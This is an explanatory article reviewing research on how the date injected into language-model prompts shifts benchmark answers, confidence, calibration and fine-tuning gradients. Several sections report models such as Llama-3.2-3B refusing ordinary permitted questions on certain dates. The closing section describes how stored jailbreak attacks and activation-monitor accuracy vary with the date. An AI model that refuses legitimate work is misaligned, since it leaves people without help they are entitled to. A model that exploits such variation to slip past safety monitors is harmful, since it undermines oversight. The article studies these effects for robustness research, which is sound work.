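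Changing the date in the prompt can shift scores enough to reorder models that perform similarly. With 26 June 2024, Qwen3-Next came first on MMLU and GPT-OSS-120B second. With 27 June, they swapped places, and Llama 3.1 70B rose from fifth to third. Without a date, the models' scores were already close, with the top two at 83.3% and 82.6% and the next three between 78.1% and 79.8%. A different date would not lift Gemma 3 4B, at 54.4%, into the top five.

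### No good or bad season

If models had learned to give worse answers in December, different models should be less accurate on the same dates. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues looked for shared patterns in the multiple-choice results and found none. Across the 27 combinations of model and dataset, the median correlation between accuracy and how late in the year the date fell was 0.02, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.53, with no common direction.

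A date that helped a model on one dataset did not tend to help it on another. The model's two scores fell on the same side of their yearly averages on 51% of dates, about what chance would give. The figure was also 51% when the researchers compared two models on the same dataset. These results don't directly refute Lynch, who measured the length of code from a different model, but they make a general winter slump in accuracy unlikely.

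Developers therefore can't improve a model by choosing a date that happened to raise its score on one set of questions, because that date is no more likely than any other to raise its score on the next set.

A model could do equally well on every date but worse with a date than without one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran the multiple-choice datasets without a date, and every model's accuracy fell within the range it had covered over the year. This suggests that including a date neither helps nor harms accuracy much. But a range over a whole year is wide, so a small gain or loss from adding a date could fall within it.

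### How to read a worst-to-best gap

The headline figures of 6 points on multiple choice and 14 on mathematics are the largest gaps for any model, and each is already the distance between the luckiest and the unluckiest date of a year. Such a distance grows with the number of dates tried, even if the date matters no more. Suppose a model's scores on different dates scatter around their average like a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Then the expected gap between best and worst is

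- 1.1σ for two dates
- 2.7σ for seven dates
- 4.1σ for 30 dates
- about 5.9σ for all 366 dates of 2024.

The gap between the best and worst dates in a year is thus about five times the typical difference between two days. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.78% of the average score, or roughly half a point. Two dates picked at random would therefore differ by about 0.6 points, whereas the best and worst dates differed by 2.11.

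The MMLU and GSM8K tests probably used fewer questions than the 14,042 and 1,319 the paper lists. A score on n questions can only change in steps of 1/n. After rounding, seven of the nine MMLU gaps are multiples of 1/285, as are all nine when the prompt includes five solved examples. Eight of the nine GSM8K gaps are multiples of 1/132. By chance, only about one figure in 35 would fit multiples of 1/285, and one in 76 would fit multiples of 1/132. This is an inference from the published numbers, and the paper doesn't mention subsets, but 285 is five questions for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and 132 is about a tenth of GSM8K. If the inference is right, the 2.11-point gap for Llama 3.1 8B is a difference of six questions. The HumanEval gaps fit the full set of 164 problems.

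For the mathematics, programming and translation tasks, the models chose each token at random according to its probability, with a fixed random seed so that a rerun would make the same draws. But once a new date changes a single token, the remaining draws apply to a different text, and the rest of the answer is in effect a new random attempt. Some of the 7.75-point average gap on GSM8K may therefore be random variation that a new seed on the same date would also produce. The paper gives no figures for a change of seed alone. The same doubt applies to the finding about step-by-step reasoning, but not to the direct multiple-choice results, which come straight from the probabilities of the answer letters.

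Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested one proprietary model, GPT-5.1, on the three multiple-choice datasets twice a day from 3 to 9 December 2025. They left the system prompt empty because OpenAI's servers add the date. Each day's two scores matched, but accuracy varied over the week by up to 4 points on GPQA, or about eight of its 198 questions. A 4-point range over seven days is a bigger effect than the same range over a year, because a year gives more chances for extreme scores. It is also less certain that the date caused the variation, because the researchers had to wait for the real date to change and OpenAI could have changed something else in the meantime.

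### Flips that cancel

A total score is a poor measure of how many answers a date affects, because answers that become right offset answers that become wrong. A November 2026 study by Zahran and colleagues counts the individual answers. They gave the six models whose templates they had examined 96 questions each from four benchmarks: GSM8K, HumanEval, four subjects from MMLU, and IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as to write more than 800 words and use no commas. All answers used greedy decoding, so the random draws that complicate the GSM8K gaps did not affect the results.

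For each of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the researchers compared nine plausible dates, meaning real dates from 2024 to 2026 on which someone could be running the system. One was a fixed baseline date in June or July 2026, and they drew the other eight at random. For each of the 36 pairs of dates, they then calculated the churn, which is the share of questions whose answers switch between correct and incorrect.

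One comparison shows how churn and accuracy come apart. On the IFEval instructions, Llama-3.1-8B gave these results for 14 July 2026 and 17 January 2026:

| | Right on 17 January | Wrong on 17 January |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 14 July | 61 | 7 |
| Wrong on 14 July | 7 | 21 |

The model scored 68 out of 96, or 70.8%, on both dates, so anyone who compared the scores would conclude that the date made no difference. Yet 14 answers had flipped, a churn of 14.6%. In general, if a answers go from right to wrong and b go from wrong to right among n questions, then

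churn = (a + b)/n and change in accuracy = |a − b|/n.

The January date shifts this model's output more than usual, and the model's average churn is lower, at 6.3%. Across all 24 combinations, the median churn was 6.6%, while accuracy changed by a median of only 2.3 points. On HumanEval, for example, 20.5% of SmolLM3's programs switched between passing and failing, while its score moved by 3.5 points.

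Coin tosses would give nearly the same result. If each of N flips is equally likely to go either way, the net change is about 0.8√N on average. A churn of 6.6% on 96 questions is about six flips, for a net change of two questions, or 2 points. Dividing by the number of questions gives

typical change in accuracy ≈ 0.8 × √(churn/n).

When the same share of answers flips on a longer test, the score changes less. If 6.6% of answers flipped across all 1,319 GSM8K questions, accuracy would typically change by about 0.6 points.

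This also suggests how much the gaps that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report would shrink on the complete datasets. With ten times as many questions, the average gap for GSM8K would shrink by a factor of √10, or 3.2, from 7.75 points to about 2.5. For MMLU, the average would fall from 2.30 points to about 0.3. These rough estimates depend on the inference about subsets and assume that no date helps or harms a model across a whole dataset.

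For someone who asks a single question, the relevant figure is churn, which doesn't shrink as a benchmark gets longer. On questions like these, about one answer in 15 switches between right and wrong when one plausible date is replaced with another.

In the examples Zahran and colleagues print, changing the date changed the models' reasoning. They asked Mistral's model whether x² − 12 satisfies Eisenstein's criterion, a test for whether a polynomial can be factored. The polynomial does, using the prime 3, and the model answered correctly when the prompt contained the date 10 February 2025. With 25 November 2025, it answered that both 2 and 3 work and that the criterion allows only one such prime, both of which are false. IBM's Granite also changed its answer between these dates when asked how many homomorphisms, or structure-preserving maps, there are from the integers to ℤ₂. It gave the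 correct answer, two, with the February date, but answered one with the November date.

### One day later

Zahran and colleagues also compared three pairs of consecutive days. The median churn was 4.3%, about as much as they got by changing how many prompts the computer processes at once. The averages for each model show that a day can matter as much as a year:

| Model | Churn between two plausible dates | Churn between consecutive days | Final answers that differ in any character | Average difference in length |
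|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 38% | 5% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 69% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 68% | 12% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.0% | 4.2% | 68% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 81% | 17% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 15.9% | 16.0% | 68% | 27% |

*The last two columns compare two plausible dates.*

Four of the models changed about as many answers when the dates were a day apart as when they were many months apart. The Llama models changed only about half as many when the dates were a day apart, probably because their output depends mainly on the month. January dates shifted Llama-3.2-3B's output five times as far from its baseline as a typical date did. The baseline date was in July, and January is the month furthest from it, so this isn't evidence of a winter effect.

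SmolLM3 and gpt-oss, which had the highest churn, reason at length before answering and sometimes never reach a final answer, which counts as wrong. On the baseline date, gpt-oss gave no final answer on 28 of the 96 IFEval instructions, and SmolLM3 gave none on 28 of the 96 HumanEval problems. Some of their churn may therefore come from whether they reach a final answer.

To test the worst case among plausible dates, Zahran and colleagues added the six dates from 2024 to 2026 that shifted each model's output the most. Between the two most different dates, the median churn rose to 12.0% and the median accuracy gap to 6.2 points. The widest gap was 24 points, between gpt-oss's IFEval scores of 49.0% on one date and 72.9% on another. Like the yearly gaps, these figures are extremes picked from many comparisons. After correcting for the number of dates tried, the researchers found no plausible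 date that lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

### What changes besides the score

Changing the date usually changes an answer's wording, even when the answer stays right or stays wrong. Between two plausible dates, most final answers differed by at least one character for every model except Mistral's. Between consecutive days, the median share that differed was still 62%. On MMLU and GSM8K, the chosen answer changed about 1.4 times as often as its correctness did (churn), because a model can also switch from one wrong answer to another.

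Different wording matters little to most chatbot users, who often get different text anyway when they ask the same thing twice. It matters more to researchers who quote or compare outputs, and to developers whose software depends on getting the same text for the same request.

To test whether the changes affect quality, Zahran and colleagues used another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, as a judge. For each of the 96 IFEval instructions, the judge compared a model's baseline answer with its answers for 10 February and 25 November 2025. The researchers did not tell the judge which date belonged to which answer. Since such judges can favour whichever answer comes first, it compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

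When the two answers differed and both were complete, the judge picked a winner in 61% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the model. It didn't pick a winner in any of the 12 trials with identical answers. Its choices were also somewhat related to quality. When only one answer passed IFEval's own check, the judge picked that answer in at least 75% of its clear verdicts.

The judge picked a winner in two out of three comparisons. This means that it seldom considers two different answers equally good, not that one date produces better answers than another. It might do the same with two answers that a model wrote on the same date with different random draws, but Zahran and colleagues don't report that comparison. The result matters most to developers who use a judge to choose between two versions of a model. If they test one version on Monday and the other on Tuesday, some verdicts may depend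 on the day.

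## How can a one-day change alter a model's confidence and its answer?

A language model gives each possible next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The scores depend on all the earlier text, including the date injected near the start of the prompt. Changing the date therefore shifts all the scores slightly for every token of the answer, even when the question is about polynomials.

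The effect of that shift depends on how close the contest was. Suppose only two options, A and B, have a realistic chance, and A's score is higher by a gap g. The probability of A is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−g)

Now suppose that a new date reduces A's lead by 0.15:

| A's lead before | A's probability before | A's lead after | A's probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 52.5% | −0.05 | 48.8% |
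| 1.00 | 73.1% | 0.85 | 70.1% |
| 3.00 | 95.3% | 2.85 | 94.5% |

In the first row, the model switches to B because A and B were nearly tied. In the last row, the same shift lowers A's probability by less than a percentage point. Confidence also changes most when the two answers are nearly tied, because a small shift δ changes the probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is largest at p = 50%.

Researchers have measured these gaps in experiments on rounding. Computers store scores with limited precision, and different ways of running the same model round them differently, so the scores shift slightly even though the prompt stays the same. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a small model on 100 school mathematics problems in two common number formats, and 59 answers differed between the formats. Where these answers diverged, the median gap between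 the top two tokens was about 0.00001, and 30 of the 59 were exact ties. The median gap was 5.9 at matched points in the answers that stayed the same.

Few positions are near ties. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Kumar R (2026) ran the small model Qwen3-0.6B in several ways that should produce identical text. All 296 first divergences had a gap of 0.375 or less, but only 10.9% of positions were that close. In *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026), the largest gap at 47 points of divergence was 0.023, compared with a median of 3.0 over all positions.

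### How confident the model was in answers that changed

The rounding experiments show what a small shift does, but not how large a date's shift is. If dates shifted the scores a lot, a model could go from 90% confidence in A to 90% confidence in B. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide a test. They divided each model's MMLU answers into those that stayed the same on every date of 2024 and those that changed on at least one, and averaged the model's confidence in each group:

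| Model | Answers that changed | Answers that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.85% | 83.71% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.59% | 92.13% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.10% | 91.62% |
| Phi-4 | 58.85% | 95.84% |
| Qwen3-Next | 64.38% | 98.82% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.69% | 98.96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.52% | 99.45% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.48% | 99.92% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.86% | 99.49% |

All nine models were less confident in the answers that changed. Llama 3.1 8B fits the near-tie explanation well, since at a confidence of 41.85%, one of the other three options could easily have been almost as likely. *ProSA* (2024) found the same relation for prompt wording, which affected models less on questions where they were more confident.

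Gemma 3 4B fits less well. At 88.86% confidence, the other options share about 11%, so the closest one scores at least 2.1 lower, a gap that a shift of 0.15 couldn't reverse.

One explanation is that Gemma's scores are more spread out. If every score in the near tie from the first table were multiplied by 20, A's lead would grow from 0.10 to 2.0 and the date's shift from 0.15 to 3.0. The answer would still flip, but the model's confidence in A before the shift would be 88% instead of 52.5%. Widely spread scores would also fit Gemma's general overconfidence. It answered only 54.4% of the MMLU questions correctly without a date, yet its confidence in the answers that never changed averaged 99.49%.

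A model can therefore be highly confident in an answer and still change it when the date changes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest using confidence to flag fragile answers, which seems reasonable if the threshold suits the model. A confidence of 80% is typical of a changing answer from Gemma 3 27B but close to the average for a stable answer from Llama 3.1 8B. The study doesn't show how many fragile answers a threshold would catch, because it gives only the average confidence for changing and stable answers, not how much the two groups overlap.

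The researchers also use confidence to explain why accuracy varied least on ARC-Challenge, where the models were more accurate and better calibrated. That is plausible, but accuracy varied most on GPQA, which is also a small test, and accuracy varies more on small tests anyway.

### What happens to calibration

A date that changes confidence or accuracy can also change calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sorted a model's answers by confidence into ten bins (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and compared confidence with accuracy in each:

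ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here N is the total number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those answers that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. If half of all answers fall into the top bin with an average confidence of 95%, and 80% of them are right, that bin adds 0.5 × (95 − 80) = 7.5 points.

The ECE differed by 2.72 points on average between the best and worst dates of 2024. The largest difference was 6.15 points, for GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA. Like the accuracy gaps, these differences compare the extremes of a whole year, so two dates picked at random would differ much less.

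These shifts don't necessarily mean that the models' confidence changed much. When a model is overconfident in every bin, the formula reduces to

ECE = average confidence − accuracy

so a date that costs six points of accuracy adds six points to the ECE even if average confidence stays put. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on GPQA varied by 6.06 points over the year, almost exactly as much as its ECE. Llama 3.1 70B is a better candidate for a real change in confidence, since its ECE varied by 0.6 to 1.1 points more than its accuracy on each of the three datasets.

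Someone who relies on a model's confidence in a particular answer needs to know how much that confidence changes from day to day. Neither Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues nor Zahran and colleagues report this. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) changed the dates attached to documents but scored the content of the answers, not their probabilities.

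A closer precedent is *Reliability Check* (2023), which compared GPT-3's confidence in individual statements under differently worded prompts. For a number of statements, confidence rose or fell by 20 percentage points or more. If two options are equally likely, moving one from 50% to 70% takes a change of about 0.85 in the difference between their scores. It is not known whether a one-day change ever shifts a model's scores that much, but anyone with access to the token probabilities could find out.

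### How one token redirects a long answer

The date can change a single-letter answer at only one token, but it can change a written answer at any token, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In the algebra problem, Llama-3.2-3B wrote that 1² + 1 = 2, which led it to the false conclusion that the polynomial has no zeros.

Suppose two versions of an answer have a constant probability h of diverging at each token. The probability that they have diverged by token T is

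1 − (1 − h)^T

With h = 0.1%, this gives about 39% for an answer of 500 tokens and 86% for one of 2,000.

Measurements of how rounding changes answers suggest that the formula is roughly right. Khan and Kumar R had Qwen3-0.6B check four guessed tokens at a time, a common way to speed up a model, and this changed 32% of answers by token 64 and 60% by token 128. A constant rate of 0.6% per token fits the first figure and predicts 54% for the second. But the rate varies widely. In *Text Speeding Itself Up*, a similar method with a finer number format changed only 6% of 100-token answers, or about 0.06% per token.

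An early difference in a model's reasoning can change the rest of its answer. Zahran and colleagues give an example from HumanEval in which SmolLM3 had to write a program that counts collisions between two groups of cars. With the baseline date, the first sentence of its reasoning placed the cars on a straight road, and the program passed the tests. With a date in the year 3304, the first sentence described an infinitely long road, and the model was still reasoning when it ran out of tokens.

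Most divergences do less damage. In *Text Speeding Itself Up*, two thirds of the answers that split from the original later shared a run of eight tokens with it again. When Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write programs in two number formats, only 26.2% of the programs were identical, but 97.6% had the same test result. In school mathematics, however, 19% of the same model's answers switched between right and wrong, probably because a program can use another variable name and still work, while a wrong number in the middle of a calculation usually makes the result wrong.

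Step-by-step reasoning makes an answer longer, so the date should affect it more. In Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning did amplify the date's effect on MMLU accuracy, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had hoped it would keep the model focused on the question. They observed that the date changed the first tokens of the reasoning, which then led to different final answers.

Random sampling may account for part of this amplification, since only the reasoning was sampled. A token whose probability falls from 95.3% to 94.5% is still chosen every time under greedy decoding, but sampling has roughly a 0.7% chance of now drawing a different token, even with the same random seed. A date can therefore change a token even when no other token was close in probability. Zahran and colleagues' greedy decoding results avoid this problem, and the models that reason at length still had the highest churn, although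 they differ from the rest in many other ways.

### Where the shift appears inside the network

A language model processes text through a series of layers (Llama-3.2-3B has 28). After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer works on. The model computes the scores for the next token from the last layer's output.

Zahran and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the hidden states of the last prompt token under different dates. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For Llama-3.2-3B on the IFEval instructions, the similarity stayed close to 1 through the first half of the network and fell to about 0.70 in the final layers.

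The date may already have an influence before the drop in the final layers, because a similarity close to 1 can hide a small difference that later layers enlarge. The dates for this test also came from a search for the dates that change the output most, so an ordinary one-day change would probably cause a smaller drop.

A flip doesn't require a large change inside the network. Du and colleagues found that rounding errors built up through the layers to a similar extent whether or not a token flipped. Whether it flipped depended mainly on the gap between the top two scores at the end.

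Zahran and colleagues measured the change in the output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible next token, they subtracted the logarithm of its probability under the new date from the logarithm of its probability under the baseline date. The KL divergence is the average of these differences, weighted by the baseline probabilities. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and can grow without limit as they become more different.

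Repeating the same date in the same setup gave a value of exactly zero. On the two benchmarks where Llama-3.2-3B was most sensitive, random dates from 2024 to 2026 gave values of about 0.001 to 0.03. The four models from other companies stayed at about 0.003 or below. The searched dates, which could come from any year, gave values of 0.19 to 0.69 for Llama on the same two benchmarks.

If two options start at 50% each, a KL divergence of 0.001 corresponds to one of them rising to 52%, and 0.03 to it rising to 62%. The values for the searched dates correspond to a rise to between 78% and 93%. The shift of 0.15 in the first table gives a KL divergence of about 0.003 when two options are nearly tied, so it is a realistic size for illustration. The comparison is rough because the reported values average over many tokens and give more weight to the early ones.

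### Would any other change do the same?

If a model is nearly tied between answers, any small change to its input might flip its choice. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU by trying six wordings of the system prompt, from an empty one to a sentence praising the assistant's intelligence. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.78% of the average score, the same as across dates. Changing the user's location in the system prompt had an effect of similar size in a preliminary test.

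They suggest that developers may keep the system prompt the same throughout the later stages of training, which would make the model brittle to any change in it. The results fit this explanation but don't test it. Testing it would require comparing two copies of a model, one trained with a fixed system prompt and the other with many different ones.

The same comparison included changes outside the system prompt. Shuffling the answer options gave a spread of 0.75%, while batch size (how many prompts the computer processes at once), number format and type of graphics processor gave spreads between 0.48% and 0.61%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the date matters more than these technical settings, but such small differences are weak evidence for that. At an accuracy of about 67%, these spreads range from a third of a percentage point to half a point, and the figures for number format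 and processor each rest on only three values.

Zahran and colleagues counted flipped answers, which gives a clearer comparison. A new batch size affects the output only through rounding. They also measured how far rounding shifts each model's output and compared this with the most disruptive real date from 2024 to 2026:

| Model | Churn from one day to the next | Churn from a new batch size | Largest shift from a real date, as a multiple of rounding |
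|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.7% | 2.9% | 3.3–14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6% | 4.7% | 7.5–39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.2% | 5.5% | 23–60 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 6.1% | 4.9% | 1.8–3.2 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 8.9% | 8.6% | 2.4–4.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 16.0% | 16.4% | 1.1–1.3 |

*The ranges in the last column cover the four benchmarks.*

The first two columns have similar values for every model, so churn seems to depend more on the model than on what disturbs it. This is clearest in SmolLM3, where about one answer in six flipped from one day to the next, even though none of the 1,096 dates shifted its output much more than rounding did. The model reasons at length, so even a tiny shift has many chances to change a token.

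The size of the shift depends partly on the month or year, though, so the date isn't pure noise. In the two Llama models, the month accounted for 41% to 63% of the variation between dates in the size of the shift (measured on a logarithmic scale). In Mistral's model, the year accounted for 83% to 95%. The models respond to the date's content, but they may respond in the same way to a place name or a job title.

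An earlier experiment shows that changing a date can affect a model's output in ways unrelated to time, even when the model was trained to use dates. In *Time-aware Prompting for Text Generation*, Cao and Wang (2022) trained an older text generator, BART, to write using document dates. One version received the date as a sentence, such as "Today is 18 January 2015", and another received it as numbers converted directly into the network's internal format. Cao and Wang then altered the dates of 2,000 test documents per dataset. The first version tended to change the dates in its output to match. The second version's output changed less, and the changes they inspected had nothing to do with time.

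Neither of the 2026 studies of injected dates shows that the effects are specific to dates. Zahran and colleagues say so, since the only other part of the system prompt they varied was the line stating the knowledge cutoff. They also cite earlier work in which changing only a prompt's formatting moved accuracy by up to 76 points, far more than any date did in their study. Unlike formatting, though, an injected date can change every day without anyone editing the prompt.

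## When does a date make a language model refuse or fail?

Dates from 2024 to 2026 change individual answers but seldom lower a model's total score by much. To find out how much a date can harm performance, Zahran and colleagues allowed any year from 0000 to 9999, which gives about 3.7 million date strings, including impossible ones such as 31 February. Testing them all would have taken too long, so the researchers searched for the date that moved the next-token probabilities furthest from those produced with the baseline date. They guided the search with the model's gradients, which estimate how much each change to the input would change the output.

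For each combination of model and benchmark, the researchers ran the search on 32 questions, used another 32 to pick the most harmful date it had tried, and kept the 96 test questions for the final score. They chose and scored dates on separate questions because the date that does worst on one set may have done so by chance. They also scored the date that changed the output most, regardless of its effect on accuracy, because picking only harmful dates would miss any that improve accuracy.

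Only the two Llama models lost a significant amount of accuracy. Five results remained significant after correction for the number of tests:

| Model | Benchmark | Searched date | Accuracy on the baseline date | Accuracy on the searched date | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 25 February 1941 | 69.8% | 51.0% | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | IFEval | 28 September 1963 | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
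| Llama-3.2-3B | IFEval | 1 July 1963 | 67.7% | 49.0% | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1 May 1342 | 87.5% | 59.4% | 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 17 January 3846 | 70.8% | 34.4% | 36.5 |

The other four models produced very different text on their searched dates, but not clearly worse text. When the researchers ignored accuracy in choosing the date, scores fell in five of these models' 16 combinations, rose in ten and stayed the same in one. Searched dates moved the output of Mistral's model up to 7.6 times as far as the strongest of 16 random dates, without significantly lowering its scores. Even a separate search for each of 32 questions changed these models' accuracy by at most 6.2 points.

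The worst possible date may do more harm than the table shows, because the search could easily miss it. The researchers checked for harm only at every tenth step and at the last step. On MMLU, they found no harmful date for Llama-3.1-8B through these checks. They found the date that lowered its score by 36.5 points only because that date shifted the output most.

A prompt that takes its date from a working clock won't contain the year 1342 or 3846, and the Llama 3.1 template doesn't read the clock. In practice, it matters more whether a future model could fail in the same way on a date people will actually use, and that depends on why the Llama models fail.

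### Refusals

Llama-3.2-3B failed mostly by refusing to answer. Zahran and colleagues read all 41 of its MMLU and IFEval answers that went from right to wrong on the dates chosen without regard to accuracy. Of these, 25 were refusals, 10 were ordinary wrong answers, and 6 did the task but opened with remarks that broke an instruction.

One of those instructions asked for more than 800 words about a quotation, without any commas. With 1 July 1963 in the prompt, the model first objected that the date was invalid because it came before the birth of the computer. It then wrote about the quotation as asked, but the answer failed because the objection contained commas. Ignoring such opening remarks shrinks the IFEval loss for that date from 18.8 points to 12.5, which is no longer significant after correction.

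Six of the 25 refusals mentioned the date, the year or the knowledge cutoff, which only modestly supports the paper's description of the refusals as often questioning the date. Most were generic, like "I can't help with that", so a user who received one would have no reason to suspect the date.

The researchers searched Llama-3.1-8B's answers for typical refusal phrases. These appeared in 33 of the 36 answers that went from right to wrong when the date was 17 January 3846, in 21 of the 29 that did so when it was 1 May 1342, and in none of the answers given with the baseline date. One answer included the words "the knowledge cutoff date is December 2023, and the current year is 3846".

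A benchmark counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so its score can't show whether the model has lost the ability to solve the problem. To test this, the researchers asked Llama-3.2-3B for the answer letter directly and compared the probabilities of the letters, so the model could not refuse. The MMLU accuracy loss with the date 25 February 1941 fell from 18.8 points to 5.2. This suggests the model probably still gave the right letter the highest probability on most of the questions it had refused. The comparison is inexact because the direct format also lowered accuracy on the baseline date, to 55.2%.

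Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested all 366 dates of 2024, but they scored their multiple-choice questions by letter probabilities, so their results on those datasets would not have shown a refusal even if a date had triggered one.

### Is the knowledge cutoff to blame?

The Llama templates state a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 directly above the current date. With a date in 1941, the prompt therefore implies that the model's training data come from the future. Zahran and colleagues tested whether this contradiction causes the losses by changing the cutoff line in Llama-3.2-3B's prompt and keeping the searched date:

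| Cutoff line in the prompt | MMLU loss, 25 February 1941 | IFEval loss, 28 September 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (original) | 18.8 points | 20.8 points |
| Moved to 1900 | 0.0 points | 5.2 points |
| Deleted | 7.3 points | 3.1 points |
| Moved to 3000 | 7.3 points | 12.5 points |

Changing only the cutoff line changed the loss, so the searched date can't be the whole cause. A cutoff in 1900 puts both dates after the cutoff, which removes the contradiction, and most of the loss disappears too. But a cutoff in the year 3000 keeps the contradiction and still removed 61% of the loss on MMLU and 40% on IFEval, so the contradiction can't be the whole cause either.

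Another possible explanation is that any edit to the prompt would weaken the dates' effect, because the researchers had searched for dates that disrupt the original version. They didn't test this by editing a line unrelated to time. The numbers are also small, since a loss of 7.3 points is seven questions out of 96.

Other models provide further evidence that the contradiction between the date and the cutoff doesn't fully explain the refusals. All four of the other templates state a cutoff, and SmolLM3's puts it directly above the date, as Llama's does. Several of these models also received searched dates before their cutoffs and didn't lose benchmark accuracy through refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused most often when the date was in 3846, which doesn't contradict a 2023 cutoff.

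Perhaps an absurd year is enough to put a Llama model off. The researchers tested this by fixing the day at 14 July and trying about 50 years between 0001 and 9999. For Llama-3.1-8B, no year changed accuracy on MMLU or GSM8K by more than 5.2 points:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Searched date | 14 July of the same year |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, year 1342 | loses 28.1 points (1 May) | no change |
| MMLU, year 3846 | loses 36.5 points (17 January) | gains 1.0 point |

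The absurdity of the year 3846 doesn't explain the refusal by itself, because the model didn't refuse when the date was in July of that year. Nobody has explained what is special about 17 January. A search on MMLU turned up this date, but using it also lowered the model's score on GSM8K by 16.7 points.

The year matters more for Llama-3.2-3B. On IFEval, 14 July lowered its score by 5 to 21 points when the year was between 1800 and 1990, but the loss disappeared by 2000. Dates in the distant past or future did less harm. The day still made a difference on MMLU, where 1 July 1963 lowered the score by 19.8 points and 14 July 1963 lowered it by only 5.2.

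The cutoff line, the year and the exact day all affect refusals. A developer can't rule out these refusals by testing a few unusual years, because a date that triggers them may be only a few days from one that doesn't.

### Clocks that have lost the time

A computer that has lost its clock setting may show 1 January 1970, the date from which it counts time. Other faulty clocks show 1 January 2000. Zahran and colleagues tested all six models with both dates. Accuracy rose or fell by at most 6.2 points, much as it did with random dates, although both dates come before every model's cutoff.

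Someone who controls a server's clock could choose a date that makes Llama-3.2-3B refuse many ordinary questions, but anyone with that control can usually do more serious damage by other means.

### Answers that never end

Among the non-Llama models, gpt-oss-20B had the largest loss, 15.6 points on IFEval with the date 31 December 2016, though the loss was not significant after correction. It also had a different cause, mostly unfinished responses. With that date, 46% of the model's responses never reached a final answer, compared with 29% with the baseline date. Of the 23 answers that went from right to wrong, 19 were unfinished.

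Many of these responses had fallen into a loop, so a higher token limit would not have helped much. With the baseline date in the prompt, raising the limit from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens changed accuracy by only about 3 points.

Real dates can also make this problem worse. When the input was dated 2 February 2024, the number of unfinished answers rose from 28 to 42 out of 96, and the score fell from 61.5% to 49.0%. That date was the worst of many tried, so some of the loss may be due to chance. Still, a developer of long-running systems has more reason to worry about endless reasoning than about refusals triggered by a date in the year 3846.

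### A different gradient from the same examples

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples. If the training code uses a chat template, the examples contain a date too. Zahran and colleagues trained copies of five models on the same 64 examples, in the same order and from the same starting point, changing only the date. They compared the gradients, which determine the direction of the first adjustment to the weights.

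For Llama-3.2-3B, the gradients on the baseline date and on a date found by search had a cosine similarity of only 0.19. Similarity to the baseline averaged 0.67 for eight random dates from any year and was 0.85 for the most disruptive of the dates tried from 2024 to 2026. In the other models, the most disruptive date was at most slightly more disruptive than a random one.

The researchers detected no difference in how the trained copies behaved, but their tests were very unlikely to reveal one. The training examples had answers of one to three words, so every copy learned to reply to IFEval's instructions in a few words, and all of them scored zero on GSM8K. When a language model judged pairs of answers from copies trained on different dates, 66 of 96 comparisons were ties, and the rest split almost evenly. Longer training on realistic data might still turn the different gradients into different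 behaviour.

### The date in safety tests

Safety tests also run under some date, and a model that refuses more often on certain dates will get different results on them. Zahran and colleagues examined three kinds of outcome. They reran attack prompts that had already succeeded in getting harmful answers from a model, counted how often models refused safe requests that merely resemble unsafe ones, and tested activation monitors, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states and flag harmful prompts. For Llama-3.2-3B, the results were:

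| Outcome | Original test date | Dates from 2024 to 2026 | 28 September 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks that still succeed | 100% | 68–85% | 34% |
| Safe requests refused | 6% | 6–9% | 18% |
| Harmless prompts flagged by the monitor | 1.0% | 0.6–1.3% | 11.6% |
| Harmful prompts missed by the monitor | 2.4% | 1.4–4.4% | 0.5% |

*The original date is 26 April 2026 for the attacks and the monitor, and 14 July 2026 for the safe requests.*

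The stored attacks' results changed most with plausible dates. All 786 attacks produced exactly the same response when rerun with the original date. More than half failed on at least one of eight random dates from 2024 to 2026, but only 2.5% failed on all eight.

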